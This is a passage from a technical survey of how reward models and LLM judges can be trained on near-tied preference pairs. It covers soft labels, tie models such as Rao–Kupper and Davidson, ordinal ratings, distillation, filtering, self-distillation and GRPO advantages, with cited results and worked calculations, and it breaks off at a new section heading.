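Soft labels give the reward margin on a close pair a finite target. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines a soft label as an estimate of the true probability that people prefer one response. A developer can estimate this from the share of annotators who chose that response, provided there are enough annotators and they represent the people whose preferences matter. With three annotators and a true split of 55 to 45, the vote is unanimous 26% of the time, so the label is 1 or 0 and the margin again has no finite target. The other votes split two to one,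 which gives a target margin of 0.69, more than three times the correct one.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, compared soft labels with majority votes. They trained Bradley–Terry reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, on datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair. They tested the reward models on RewardBench and on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Always predicting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

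| Training set | Labels | RewardBench accuracy | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Soft | 71.7% | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref | Majority | 75.9% | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3 | Soft | 79.4% | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3 | Majority | 77.7% | 60.3% | 0.285 |

Soft labels made confidence better calibrated on PPE-P, though three of the four models still did worse there than a constant forecast of 50%. Their effect on ranking was inconsistent. With MultiPref, soft labels lowered accuracy by about four points on RewardBench and raised it by two on PPE-P. These results are for pairs in general, so they don't show how either method ranks near-tied ones.

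Fang and colleagues also found that soft labels produced smaller margins than majority votes. That would be most useful if the margins shrank on the pairs people dispute, but *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models gave similar margins to disputed and agreed pairs, even after training on every annotator's label separately. Training on separate labels produces the same average gradient as training on a soft label equal to the share of votes, so a reward model trained on soft labels may also learn to be less confident in general without learning which new pairs people will disagree about.

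A small margin can reflect either indifference or disagreement, so Fang and colleagues have the model output a mean and a variance for each response. Preference labels can't determine both, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. The researchers therefore add two labels per response, which record whether it clears a low and a high bar for quality. When a DeepSeek model supplied these labels, training on MultiPref raised accuracy to 80.4% on RewardBench, but accuracy on PPE-P was 58.2%, below the 59.3% from soft labels alone. Some of the RewardBench gain probably comes from the DeepSeek model's judgments of quality, which the other reward models didn't receive.

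Label smoothing is the cheapest of these methods because it needs no extra annotation. It assumes that every label has the same chance ε of being wrong and trains toward a target of 1 − ε instead of 1. With ε at 0.1, the loss on every pair is lowest at a margin of 2.20. This prevents extreme overconfidence, but the margin is still eleven times the correct one for a pair with a 55 to 45 preference split. Setting ε to 0.45 would correct the margin for the close pair but remove most of what the model could learn from clear ones. Smoothing doesn't identify which pairs are close, so any improvement in ranking has to come from discouraging memorisation.

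### Adding a tie as a third outcome

When annotators can record a tie, the reward model can learn from it directly. The Rao–Kupper model does this with a parameter ν that is at least 1:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + \nu e^{r_B}} = \sigma(d - \log \nu)$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = (\nu^2 - 1)\,\sigma(d - \log \nu)\,\sigma(-d - \log \nu)$$

The probability that B wins is σ(−*d* − log ν). The model assumes that people call a tie when the difference they observe is smaller than log ν, the smallest difference they can perceive. The loss for a decisive label is the same as Meta's loss with a required margin of log ν. The model adds a loss for ties, which pulls *d* towards zero.

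Davidson's model, from 1970, makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two responses' strengths, where a response's strength is *e* raised to its score:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{e^{d/2}}{e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + \delta} \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\delta}{e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + \delta}$$

Two equal responses tie with probability δ/(2 + δ). Some papers write 2ν for δ, so a reimplementation should check which convention its source uses. With ν = 1.5 and δ = 0.5, both models give equal responses a 20% chance of a tie, but they diverge as the margin grows:

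| Margin *d* | Rao–Kupper: win, tie, loss | Davidson: win, tie, loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.64, 0.16, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.18, 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.93, 0.04, 0.03 | 0.86, 0.10, 0.04 |

Davidson's model suits data in which people sometimes call a tie even when one response is clearly better.

The choice of tie model also affects what happens when a developer discards ties. Under Davidson's model, the remaining votes follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019, *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*), so ordinary training can recover the true margins. Under the Rao–Kupper model, the remaining votes are more one-sided than Bradley–Terry predicts. With ν = 1.5, a true margin of 1 would look like 1.19. Discarding ties doesn't reverse the order of any pair under either model.

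Reward models can also learn from ties without a new probability model. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes earlier work that counted a tie as half a win and half a loss, which for a reward model is a soft label of 0.5. When a tied pair has a margin of 1, the loss gradient that pushes the margin back towards zero has a magnitude of 0.23 with this label, compared with 0.19 for Davidson's model with δ = 0.5 and 0.45 for Rao–Kupper with ν = 1.5.

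### What the tie models changed in practice

Liu and colleagues assume that people's preferences follow the Rao–Kupper model, which allows ties, but that annotators must always name a winner and choose at random when responses tie. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those labels underestimates margins by at most log((1 + ν²)/(2ν)), where ν is the Rao–Kupper tie parameter. With ν = 1.5, a true margin of 1 becomes 0.96, which hardly matters. With ν = 5, where equal responses tie two thirds of the time, it becomes 0.58.

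The learned margin always has the same sign as the true one and grows with it, so with unlimited data the two models would rank every pair identically. The theorem therefore gives reason to expect more accurate confidence from a tie model, but not better ranking. In a simulation with known rewards, the model with ties reduced the average error in the margin by only 0.02 to 0.04 points.

They also tested a correction for datasets without ties, using it with DPO and scoring each response by how much more probable training had made it. On HH-RLHF, a 160-million-parameter policy ranked 53.3% of test pairs correctly without the correction and 60.4% with it at ν = 5. Undoing the shrinkage would not change the ranking, so it can't explain the gain.

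The correction also appears to change the margin in the wrong direction. The algorithm calculates the larger true margin that would explain the current one and puts that larger value into the loss, so training stops at a smaller margin (0.33 instead of 0.58 in the ν = 5 example). To recover the true margin, a reimplementation would need to shrink the current margin inside the loss.

Liu and colleagues wanted to test real ties but had no human-labelled ones, which they name as the study's main limitation. They instead asked two language models whether the responses in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 70B marked 847 as ties and Qwen2 72B marked 3,553, so the number of ties depends heavily on the labeller.

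They then trained policies with 2.8 billion parameters on mixtures of tied and untied pairs, and one language model judged the responses of policies trained on the other model's labels. The Rao–Kupper version of DPO beat ordinary DPO by a wider margin as the share of ties rose, and the margin was widest when every training pair was a tie. But in that case ordinary DPO learns only from nearly arbitrary winners, while the Rao–Kupper version learns to leave the policy nearly unchanged. The result is good evidence that naming winners in tied pairs does harm, but it does not show that either policy became better at telling close responses apart.

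Chen, Yang and colleagues ran a more informative test, also with DPO, in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024). They sampled 32 translations of each Chinese sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. They set both tie models so that two equally good responses would tie half the time.

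Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scored translation as the winner, made the translations worse. Adding them to the Rao–Kupper and Davidson versions did not, and these policies reached about the same quality as DPO on clear pairs alone while staying closer to the original model. The margins on held-out pairs show what the policies learned:

| Training | Margin on clear pairs (mean ± standard deviation) | Margin on tied pairs |
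|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| Davidson, clear and tied pairs | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

After DPO on clear pairs, margins varied as widely on tied pairs as on clear ones. With the tie models, the spread on tied pairs fell much further than the average margin on clear pairs, so the change was more than a uniform shrinking of margins. When the Rao–Kupper rule was used to sort pairs into clear and tied, accuracy on tied pairs rose from 33.1% to 71.7%, while accuracy on clear pairs fell from 87.1% to 74.5%.

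Ranking seems to have changed much less. When tested on clear pairs, DPO trained on clear pairs and the Rao–Kupper version both had an average margin of about two thirds of a standard deviation, which suggests that they picked the better translation about equally often. The tests did not measure how often a model picked the better translation within a tied pair. A soft label of 0.5 would also have been a harder baseline to beat than DPO with a named winner.

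Both studies trained policies, so they are indirect evidence about scalar reward models. *Reward Lightning* (2026) trained a reward model for generated video and reports the same pattern. The ordinary loss often gave tied pairs sizeable margins, while a loss that accounts for ties clustered their margins near zero.

### Learning how far apart the ratings are

Annotators who can record a tie can often also record how strongly they prefer a response. Afsharrad and colleagues use the whole scale, from −3 (much worse) through 0 (about equal) to +3 (much better). Their model, the ordered logit, places thresholds along the margin, and the probability of each rating depends on how the margin compares with the thresholds on either side of that rating. With only three ratings and symmetrical thresholds, this is the Rao–Kupper model. Training fits the thresholds along with the scores, so developers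 don't have to guess them.

A model that puts every training pair between the right thresholds can still lower its loss by scaling up all its scores and thresholds by the same factor. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this runaway growth by penalizing large thresholds. Hard labels cause the same problem.

They trained three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on two sets of human ratings. These are the average RewardBench accuracies:

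| Base model and training set | Required margin | Weighted loss | Soft labels | Ordered logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | 80.2% | 75.7% | 72.2% | 84.3% |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 74.9% | 80.0% | 69.4% | 77.9% |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer2 | 76.8% | 78.1% | 80.7% | 76.8% |
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 77.1% | 78.1% | 80.5% | 80.7% |
| Mistral, HelpSteer3 | 72.7% | 75.6% | 69.9% | 74.9% |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer3 | 70.7% | 73.0% | 70.0% | 76.4% |

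The ordered logit did best in three of the six rows and had the highest average, 78.5% compared with 76.8% for the weighted loss. The ranking of the methods changes so much between rows that a developer could not safely predict which would do best on a new base model.

The Llama version trained on HelpSteer2 made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 under the plain Bradley–Terry loss, and the average margin on those errors was 0.50 instead of 3.83. The threshold penalty probably explains part of the smaller margins, since it keeps the whole reward scale small. It can't explain the drop in errors, because changing the scale doesn't change how responses are ranked.

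Another test also suggests that the scores themselves improved. Afsharrad and colleagues froze reward models trained with the older methods and then fitted thresholds to them. If the ordered logit only corrected confidence, this should have worked about as well as learning scores and thresholds together. On 448 held-out pairs, the best frozen model predicted the human rating to within one level 48.7% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the jointly trained model. This is the best evidence here that graded labels can improve a reward model's scores as well as lower its confidence, although the paper does not break the results down by how close the pairs were.

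### Ordinal probabilistic rewards

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) changes the model's output instead of the labels. Its reward model gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9, taken from the probabilities that the language model assigns to those digits as its next word. Training maximises the probability that a rating drawn for the chosen response is higher than one drawn for the rejected response:

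$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p_{\text{chosen}}(s) \sum_{t<s} p_{\text{rejected}}(t)$$

Suppose the chosen response is equally likely to score 6 or 7, and the rejected one 5 or 6. The chosen response scores higher 75% of the time, and the two tie at 6 the other 25%. That 25% could serve as the probability of a tie, but the loss counts it as a failure and pushes the two distributions apart. With one hard label per pair, the method therefore has the same bias towards wide margins as Bradley–Terry, except that its scale limits the margin to eight points.

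The final score is the probability-weighted average rating, which is 6.5 for the chosen response in this example and 5.5 for the other. When the researchers instead used only the most probable rating, performance fell by 8.7% to 17.5%, mainly because many responses then tied.

The cleanest comparison with Bradley–Terry used the same 32-billion-parameter base model and changed only the loss. The new loss was better by 1.1% to 2.1% across the benchmarks. In a separate role-play test, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the new loss on a mix of role-play and general data ranked 74.4% of pairs correctly. Accuracy was 73.8% with ordinary Bradley–Terry and 75.3%, the highest of the three, with a baseline called Bradley–Terry with margin.

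An extension called Region Flooding Tuning adds a label of good, normal or bad to each response and steers the response's ratings towards 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3 respectively. This could help with near-tied pairs, because two good responses should both stay near the top of the scale however often training compares them. The extension raised the role-play result to 75.8%. On general benchmarks, the 32-billion-parameter model's score rose from 66.1% to 67.3% on tests with checkable answers but fell from 91.3% to 88.9% on RewardBench. The researchers suspect that noise in the quality labels, which came partly from AI, caused the uneven results.

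The extension also halved the model's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, from 10.6% to 5.2%. The untrained base model had an error of 26.7%. The comparison didn't include a Bradley–Terry model, so it can't show whether the probabilistic output is better calibrated than an ordinary score. The gain from the extension more likely comes from the quality labels, which rate each response on its own and so provide information that a comparison between two similar responses cannot.

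## Supervised fine-tuning of judges that write out their reasoning

Supervised fine-tuning can train a judge to write only a verdict, such as "A", or to write its reasoning and then the verdict. The training set in *AdaGuard* (2026), a paper on judges that check text against safety policies, contains three versions of each judgment from a teacher model: one with only the verdicts, one with all the reasoning, and one with reasoning only for the policies that the teacher rated difficult.

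### Training on the verdict alone

Fine-tuning raises the probability that the model gives to each token of the target, where a token is a word or part of a word. If the verdict is a single token, A or B, and the model gives almost no probability to any other token, then:

$$P(A) = \sigma(z_A - z_B)$$

Here $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the raw scores the model gives the two tokens before converting those scores to probabilities. The training loss is therefore the Bradley–Terry loss with $z_A - z_B$ in place of the margin. It has the same weakness on close pairs, where a large model can memorise noisy labels.

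Because a pairwise judge may favour whichever response comes first, developers often train it on both orders.

*Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of target directly, but on contract review rather than response pairs. It trains a 9-billion-parameter model to decide whether a contract supports, contradicts or does not mention a given statement. Training on verdict-only targets raised accuracy on 2,091 test questions from 74.7% to 89.6%, while training on targets that also contained reasoning and quotations raised it only to 79.7%. When prompted for evidence, the verdict-only model still quoted the contract, and its quotations matched human-marked passages about as well as the other model's did.

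The task probably favoured verdict-only training, because the same 17 statements recur in every contract and a model can score 65.9% without reading the contract by always giving the usual answer for each statement. Response pairs rarely offer such a shortcut. Nayakanti and colleagues also trained each version only once. Their result is a reason to include a verdict-only baseline, but it does not show which training target works better on near-tied pairs.

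### Distilling a teacher's judgments

Distillation usually has three steps:

1. **Sample.** A stronger model compares the two responses in writing and gives a verdict.
2. **Filter.** The developer keeps judgments that match the gold label and follow the required format.
3. **Train.** The student learns to predict each token of the judgments that remain.

For a judgment with reasoning tokens $t_1$ to $t_n$ and a verdict $v$, the loss is:

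$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(t_i \mid \text{pair}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}) - \log P(v \mid \text{pair}, t_1, \dots, t_n)$$

The verdict may be only one token in a 300-token judgment, and it is easy to predict once the reasoning has explained why one response is better. Nearly all the training therefore teaches the student to imitate the reasoning, and the student can lower its loss a great deal by learning the teacher's phrasing without getting better at choosing the winner.

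Distillation is still useful as preparation for reinforcement learning. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), judges trained with reinforcement learning but without distillation first agreed less with the gold-standard judge.

### Why filtering is weaker on close pairs

A teacher makes more mistakes on close pairs, so the filter removes more of those pairs. The student then trains on fewer of the examples it most needs. The judgments on close pairs that pass the filter are also less trustworthy.

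Suppose every gold label is correct, and the teacher either detects the real difference or picks a winner at random. If its accuracy is *a*, its verdict is random on a share 2(1 − *a*) of pairs, and half of those random verdicts pass the filter. The share of passing judgments that are right by luck is therefore:

$$\frac{1-a}{a}$$

The share of training examples whose reasoning led to the right answer only by chance would be 5% for a teacher with 95% accuracy, 25% at 80% and 67% at 60%.

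Resampling until a judgment matches the label makes this worse. Nayakanti and colleagues drew 32 more judgments for each of the 1,584 training questions that their student first got wrong, and at least one matched the label for 78.8% of the questions. A model that is right only 5% of the time would do about as well with 32 attempts. With two possible verdicts, random guessing would match the label within four attempts 94% of the time. A developer who resamples should record how many attempts matched and be wary of pairs where few did.

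The filter is also worse at catching wrong labels on close pairs. If 30% of labels are wrong and the teacher's errors are independent of them, filtering with a teacher that is right 95% of the time cuts the share of wrong labels to about 2%. With a teacher that is right 60% of the time, 22% of the remaining labels are wrong, and those examples teach the student to argue for the worse response.

Even strong models often reach the right verdict for questionable reasons. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared judges' criticisms with those of human annotators on HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset. The judges' criticisms were flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from RM-R1, a judge with 7 billion parameters. The researchers found far fewer such cases in mathematics, where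 a wrong method seldom produces the right number.

A filter that checks only the verdict would keep a judgment that agrees with a human expert's choice for different reasons, as in an example from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. A user asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The expert preferred response B, mainly because A left out the product's name, used hashtags and broke the limit. OpenAI's o3 chose B and identified three of the expert's four points. The smaller o3-mini also chose B, but it praised B's emoji and clear labels and identified none of the expert's points.

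Across HelpSteer3, the best models in that study recovered only about 40% of the reasons annotators gave. Both studies may overstate the problem, because a judge can have a good reason that the annotator did not mention. Neither study breaks down its results by how close the responses were.

### VA-Judger: filtering on reasons as well as verdicts

In *VA-Judger*, Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026) measured how much less reliable their teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was on close pairs, and changed their method to account for this. Their judge, fine-tuned from Qwen3-Omni, compares two video clips with sound that a model has generated from the same text prompt. It scores each clip from 1 to 10 on five dimensions: match to the prompt, consistency of sound and picture, audio quality, video quality, and completeness. It then picks the clip with the higher total.

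They trained the judge in three stages, moving from easy pairs to hard ones:

1. **Easy pairs.** They made 4,390 pairs with clips from two different generators, one much better than the other. In a pilot with 200 pairs, Gemini agreed with people on 80%, so they used its judgments without collecting human labels for the full set. This stage mainly taught the format and how to spot large differences.
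2. **Hard pairs.** They made 9,146 pairs by running the same generator twice on the same prompt. Gemini agreed with people on only 60% of 200 such pairs in a second pilot. Annotators therefore labelled every hard pair, choosing a winner and marking the dimensions that justified the choice. Gemini wrote the judgments, and 4,436 passed the filter.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** They applied GRPO to 9,136 of the hard pairs, leaving out ten for which annotators had given no reason within the five dimensions. Half the reward was for choosing the right clip. The other half was the share of the annotator's dimensions on which the judge scored that clip higher.

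The second stage used a stricter filter than usual. A judgment had to follow the format, choose the same winner as the annotator, and give that clip a strictly higher score on every dimension the annotator had marked. Only 48.5% of the pairs produced a usable judgment. The third stage brought back the remaining pairs, because reinforcement learning requires only the annotator's choices, not a written judgment to copy.

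The filter makes verdicts that are right by luck less likely to pass, but it checks only the scores, not the explanations. A sample judgment from the finished model includes the criticism that one clip "uses a real-name actress for the voiceover instead of an adult woman". This criticism makes little sense, but a filter on scores would not catch it.

The table gives accuracy against human preferences on pairs outside the training set. The middle column gives accuracy on near-tied pairs, in the sense that both clips in a pair came from the same generator.

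| Model | Easy pairs (400) | Hard pairs (250) | Pairs from unseen generators (500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni before training, with reasoning | 63.3% | 54.8% | 55.0% |
| VA-Judger | 76.3% | 66.0% | 63.4% |

On hard pairs, the student's accuracy rose from near chance to about two thirds. Its teacher, Gemini, scored 60% in the pilot, but on different pairs, and the samples are too small to show that the student is more accurate. The paper does not report how often annotators agreed with one another, so we can't tell how much of the remaining error came from the labels.

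Huang and colleagues do not report accuracy after each stage, so it is unclear whether the 11-point gain on hard pairs came mostly from supervised fine-tuning, mostly from reinforcement learning, or from both. They also did not compare the easy-to-hard order with a random mixture of the same pairs. The second stage ran for 1,000 updates of 128 examples each, or about 29 passes through 4,436 judgments. This much repetition makes memorisation a concern, and a test after each stage would have shown whether it did any harm.

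The teacher's accuracy would probably also drop on hard pairs of text responses. The untrained judge that de Oliveira and colleagues tested on medical answers showed a similar drop from easy pairs to hard ones. The exact rates will differ, because some of Gemini's errors must have come from failing to see or hear a fault, while a text judge receives every word as input. A developer working with text could ask annotators which qualities decided their choice, filter on those qualities as well as the verdict, and use the discarded pairs for reinforcement learning. Nobody has yet shown that these steps give the same gain on text.

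### Counterfactual pairs for small pointwise judges

Another way to get sound reasons is to build pairs in which the decisive difference is known. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad et al., 2026) does this for judges that decide whether a single response meets a criterion, such as containing no criminal advice. Ordinary training data for such a judge contains responses to many different prompts. These responses differ in so many ways that the labels do not isolate what the criterion depends on.

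For each labelled response, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote another response to the same prompt that should get the opposite label. DeepSeek-R1 checked each pair in both orders, and a pair was kept only if both verdicts agreed with the intended labels. Failed pairs were retried up to a fixed number of times. The sizes of the training sets imply that about 99% of items yielded a pair when the criterion was whether text reads as AI-generated, but only about 85% did when it was factual correctness.

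They trained Qwen3-8B on the original single responses and the new pairs together, with reasoning before each verdict. For the single responses, they used the student's own reasoning when it reached the right verdict and the teacher's reasoning otherwise. The finished judge scores one response at a time.

The table averages results over six criteria, with a separately trained version of the judge for each. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "meets the criterion" and "does not meet the criterion".

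| Training | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 74.5 |
| Pairs only | 75.9 |
| Single responses only | 87.9 |
| Two separately trained judges, merged | 86.6 |
| Single responses and pairs together | 90.4 |

Merging means averaging the weights of one judge trained on single responses and another trained on pairs. An earlier judge, Prometheus 2, had done better with merging than with joint training. Zangooei and colleagues explain the difference by how sharply each loss rises as a parameter moves away from its best value, which is called the curvature. For a single parameter, joint training settles at:

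$$\theta_{\text{joint}} = \frac{w\,h_{\text{single}}\,\theta_{\text{single}} + (1-w)\,h_{\text{pair}}\,\theta_{\text{pair}}}{w\,h_{\text{single}} + (1-w)\,h_{\text{pair}}}$$

Here *w* is the share of single-response examples, each *h* is a curvature, and $\theta_{\text{single}}$ and $\theta_{\text{pair}}$ are the best values for the two kinds of data. Suppose $\theta_{\text{single}}$ is 0 with curvature 4, $\theta_{\text{pair}}$ is 1 with curvature 1, and *w* is one half. Joint training gives 0.2, which is closer to $\theta_{\text{single}}$ because its curvature is higher, while an equal merge gives 0.5. Merging moves every parameter by the same fraction, even those about which the pairs provide almost no information.

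The theory explains why joint training can beat merging, but it doesn't establish whether the pairs caused the gain over training on single responses. Joint training also used about twice as many examples, including newly written responses with checked labels. Zangooei and colleagues did not test adding those responses as single examples, which would have shown whether comparing them mattered. They trained each version once, so the small gains on some criteria could be due to chance. On factual correctness, the same question could appear in both the training and test sets with different answers, and a new training response might resemble the test answer.

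The pairs are also often not close. In the paper's worked example, someone asks how to pickpocket a stranger, and one response gives tips while the other refuses. Any competent judge should see that difference. For judges that use a graded scale, Zangooei and colleagues suggest writing a second response that differs from the first by just one level. That would suit near-tied pairs much better, but they have not tested it.

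### Using written feedback to supervise chosen tokens

In a close pair, one response may be more accurate and the other easier to read, so the verdict may depend on which quality the judge gives more weight to. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, used annotators' written reasons to teach judges how to make this choice. Their training data came from HelpSteer3, where each preference has a one- or two-sentence explanation.

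The judge first writes its own judgment without seeing the explanation. A slowly updated copy of the same model then reads that judgment with the explanation added to its prompt. The copy acts as the teacher, but it does not write anything. At each position in the judgment, it supplies the probabilities it would give to the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them:

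$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\log\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}$$

*T* is the number of tokens in the judgment, $p_t(v)$ is the student's probability for token *v* at position *t*, and $q_t(v)$ is the teacher's. The loss is zero where the two probabilities match, so the student learns most where the explanation would have changed what it wrote. In a sample of 102 judgments, the passages that named or defined a criterion made up 16.7% of the tokens but 44.4% of the loss.

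Hong and colleagues then trained on only some positions, which they chose by entropy. Entropy is low when a model puts most of its probability on one token and high when it spreads the probability over many. In one case, an annotator had called a response "difficult to read", and the teacher put nearly all its probability on the word "Readability". In another, the student gave "Originality" a probability of 83%, but the annotator had stressed verifiable facts, and the teacher spread its probability over "Correctness", "Fidelity" and other words.

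They suspected that the first kind of position teaches the student to memorise a particular word, while the second teaches the idea behind it. They therefore dropped the 70% of positions in each judgment where the explanation had lowered the entropy most, and trained on the rest.

They compared this with self-distillation on every position and with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that here rewarded only a correct final verdict. The table gives results for a judge with 30 billion parameters. The first five rows show accuracy on response pairs in general, and the last shows how often the responses the judge chose beat a reference response.

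| Test | Dr. GRPO | Self-distillation, all positions | Self-distillation, chosen positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, overall | 85.8% | 85.5% | 87.8% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.1% | 76.7% | 80.5% |
| RewardBench 2, overall (without Ties) | 74.8% | 74.8% | 77.2% |
| RewardBench 2, factuality | 71.8% | 78.5% | 79.2% |
| RewardBench 2, mathematics | 87.4% | 81.4% | 84.2% |
| Creative writing, win rate | 55.6% | 61.2% | 63.2% |

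The creative-writing test is the most relevant to close pairs, because one model, GLM-4.5-Air, wrote all eight responses to each prompt. Each judge picked the best response in a knockout tournament, and Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the winner with the reference. Self-distillation on chosen positions gave a win rate 7.6 points higher than Dr. GRPO, compared with 5.6 points higher for self-distillation on every position.

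Hong and colleagues did not measure how close the eight responses were or report the win rate of a randomly chosen one. The result also depends on a single language model's judgments of creative writing. They did not use the judges to train a policy, so the gain applies only to picking among finished responses.

Self-distillation used the annotators' explanations, while Dr. GRPO used only their verdicts, so much of the gain over Dr. GRPO may come from the extra information rather than the training method.

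The choice of positions has better support. With the 30-billion-parameter judge, keeping the recommended positions gave an average accuracy of 82.5% over the two benchmarks, compared with 79.6% when a random 70% of positions were dropped. The opposite choice, keeping the positions where entropy fell most, gave 79.2%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, however, the opposite choice was only 0.7 points worse than the recommended one, so the advantage may depend on the model.

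The method also needs explanations that identify what decided the preference. Longer feedback did not help the smaller judge, which scored 77.7% with detailed criteria written by Claude Opus 4.8 and 79.0% with the annotators' short explanations. Annotators may find it hardest to give a clear reason when two responses are nearly equal, which would make the feedback weakest on the closest pairs. Hong and colleagues removed ties from the training data, so the judge had no examples of when to call two responses equal.

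After removing ties and multilingual examples from HelpSteer3, they found that about 35% of the remaining rows were exact duplicates. Of the roughly 1,550 distinct validation examples left, about 920 also appeared in the training set. A judge trained on the uncleaned data could therefore score well on that validation set by memorizing the answers.

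## Training a pairwise judge with group-normalised reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a judge to copy written judgments, but good ones are scarce for close pairs. Reinforcement learning requires only a gold label for each pair, and the usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

### One GRPO step

A training step on one response pair works like this:

1. **Sample.** The judge reads the prompt and both responses and writes *G* judgments. Each contains some reasoning and then a verdict, A or B.
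2. **Reward.** A judgment earns 1 if its verdict matches the gold label and 0 otherwise. *S2J* (2025) gives this as the standard reward for pairwise judges.
3. **Normalise.** The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. **Update.** Training raises the probability of the judgments that did better than average and lowers the probability of the others.

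The third step produces the group-normalised advantage of judgment *i*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar{r}$ the group mean and *s* the standard deviation. If a share *m* of the verdicts are correct, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$, so the two possible advantages are:

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-m}{m}} \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{m}{1-m}}$$

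With eight judgments per group, they take these values:

| Correct verdicts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

The rarer outcome always gets the advantage with the larger magnitude. When seven verdicts are correct and one is wrong, the wrong one is pushed down seven times as hard as each correct one is pushed up. Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by *G* − 1 and makes every advantage about 6% smaller. Most implementations also add a small constant to the denominator so that a unanimous group produces advantages of zero instead of an error.

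The update maximises this objective:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)\;-\;\beta D$$

$T_i$ is the number of tokens in judgment *i*. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the judge wrote it, so it starts at 1. Clipping limits how far one batch can move the judge. With ε at 0.2, the clipped term stops raising the probability of a token in a rewarded judgment once it is 20% more likely than before, and stops lowering the probability of a token in a penalised judgment once it is 20% less likely. The last term penalises drift from a frozen reference model, where *D* measures the drift and β sets the penalty's strength.

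Every token in a judgment gets the same advantage, whether it is in a sentence about the decisive flaw or in an irrelevant remark about formatting.

### Why undecided pairs dominate training

If each verdict on a pair is correct with probability *p*, a group of eight verdicts is unanimous with probability $p^8 + (1-p)^8$. A unanimous group provides no training signal. The last column below gives the mean absolute advantage, counting unanimous groups as zero.

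| Chance that each verdict is correct | Unanimous groups | Average size of an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.93 |
| 70% | 5.8% | 0.82 |
| 90% | 43% | 0.42 |
| 95% | 66% | 0.23 |

If a batch is split evenly between pairs the judge gets right 50% of the time and pairs it gets right 95% of the time, the first group supplies about 80% of the total training signal. If training raises accuracy on the second group to 99% and leaves the first at 50%, the first group's share rises to 95%.

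This is useful when the undecided pairs have right answers, because it concentrates training on what the judge has yet to learn. But the calculation is the same for two equally good responses with an arbitrary label. The judge has no basis for choosing between them, so its verdicts split and the pair produces nearly the largest possible update.

A judge can also be unsure of a pair without giving mixed verdicts. If it always picks the first response, it is right every time in one order and wrong every time in the other. Both groups are unanimous, so neither gives GRPO a training signal. Judges do show this kind of position bias. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, not trained as a judge, picked the better response on 67.4% of JudgeBench pairs in one order and 42.3% in the other.

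### What a wrong gold label does

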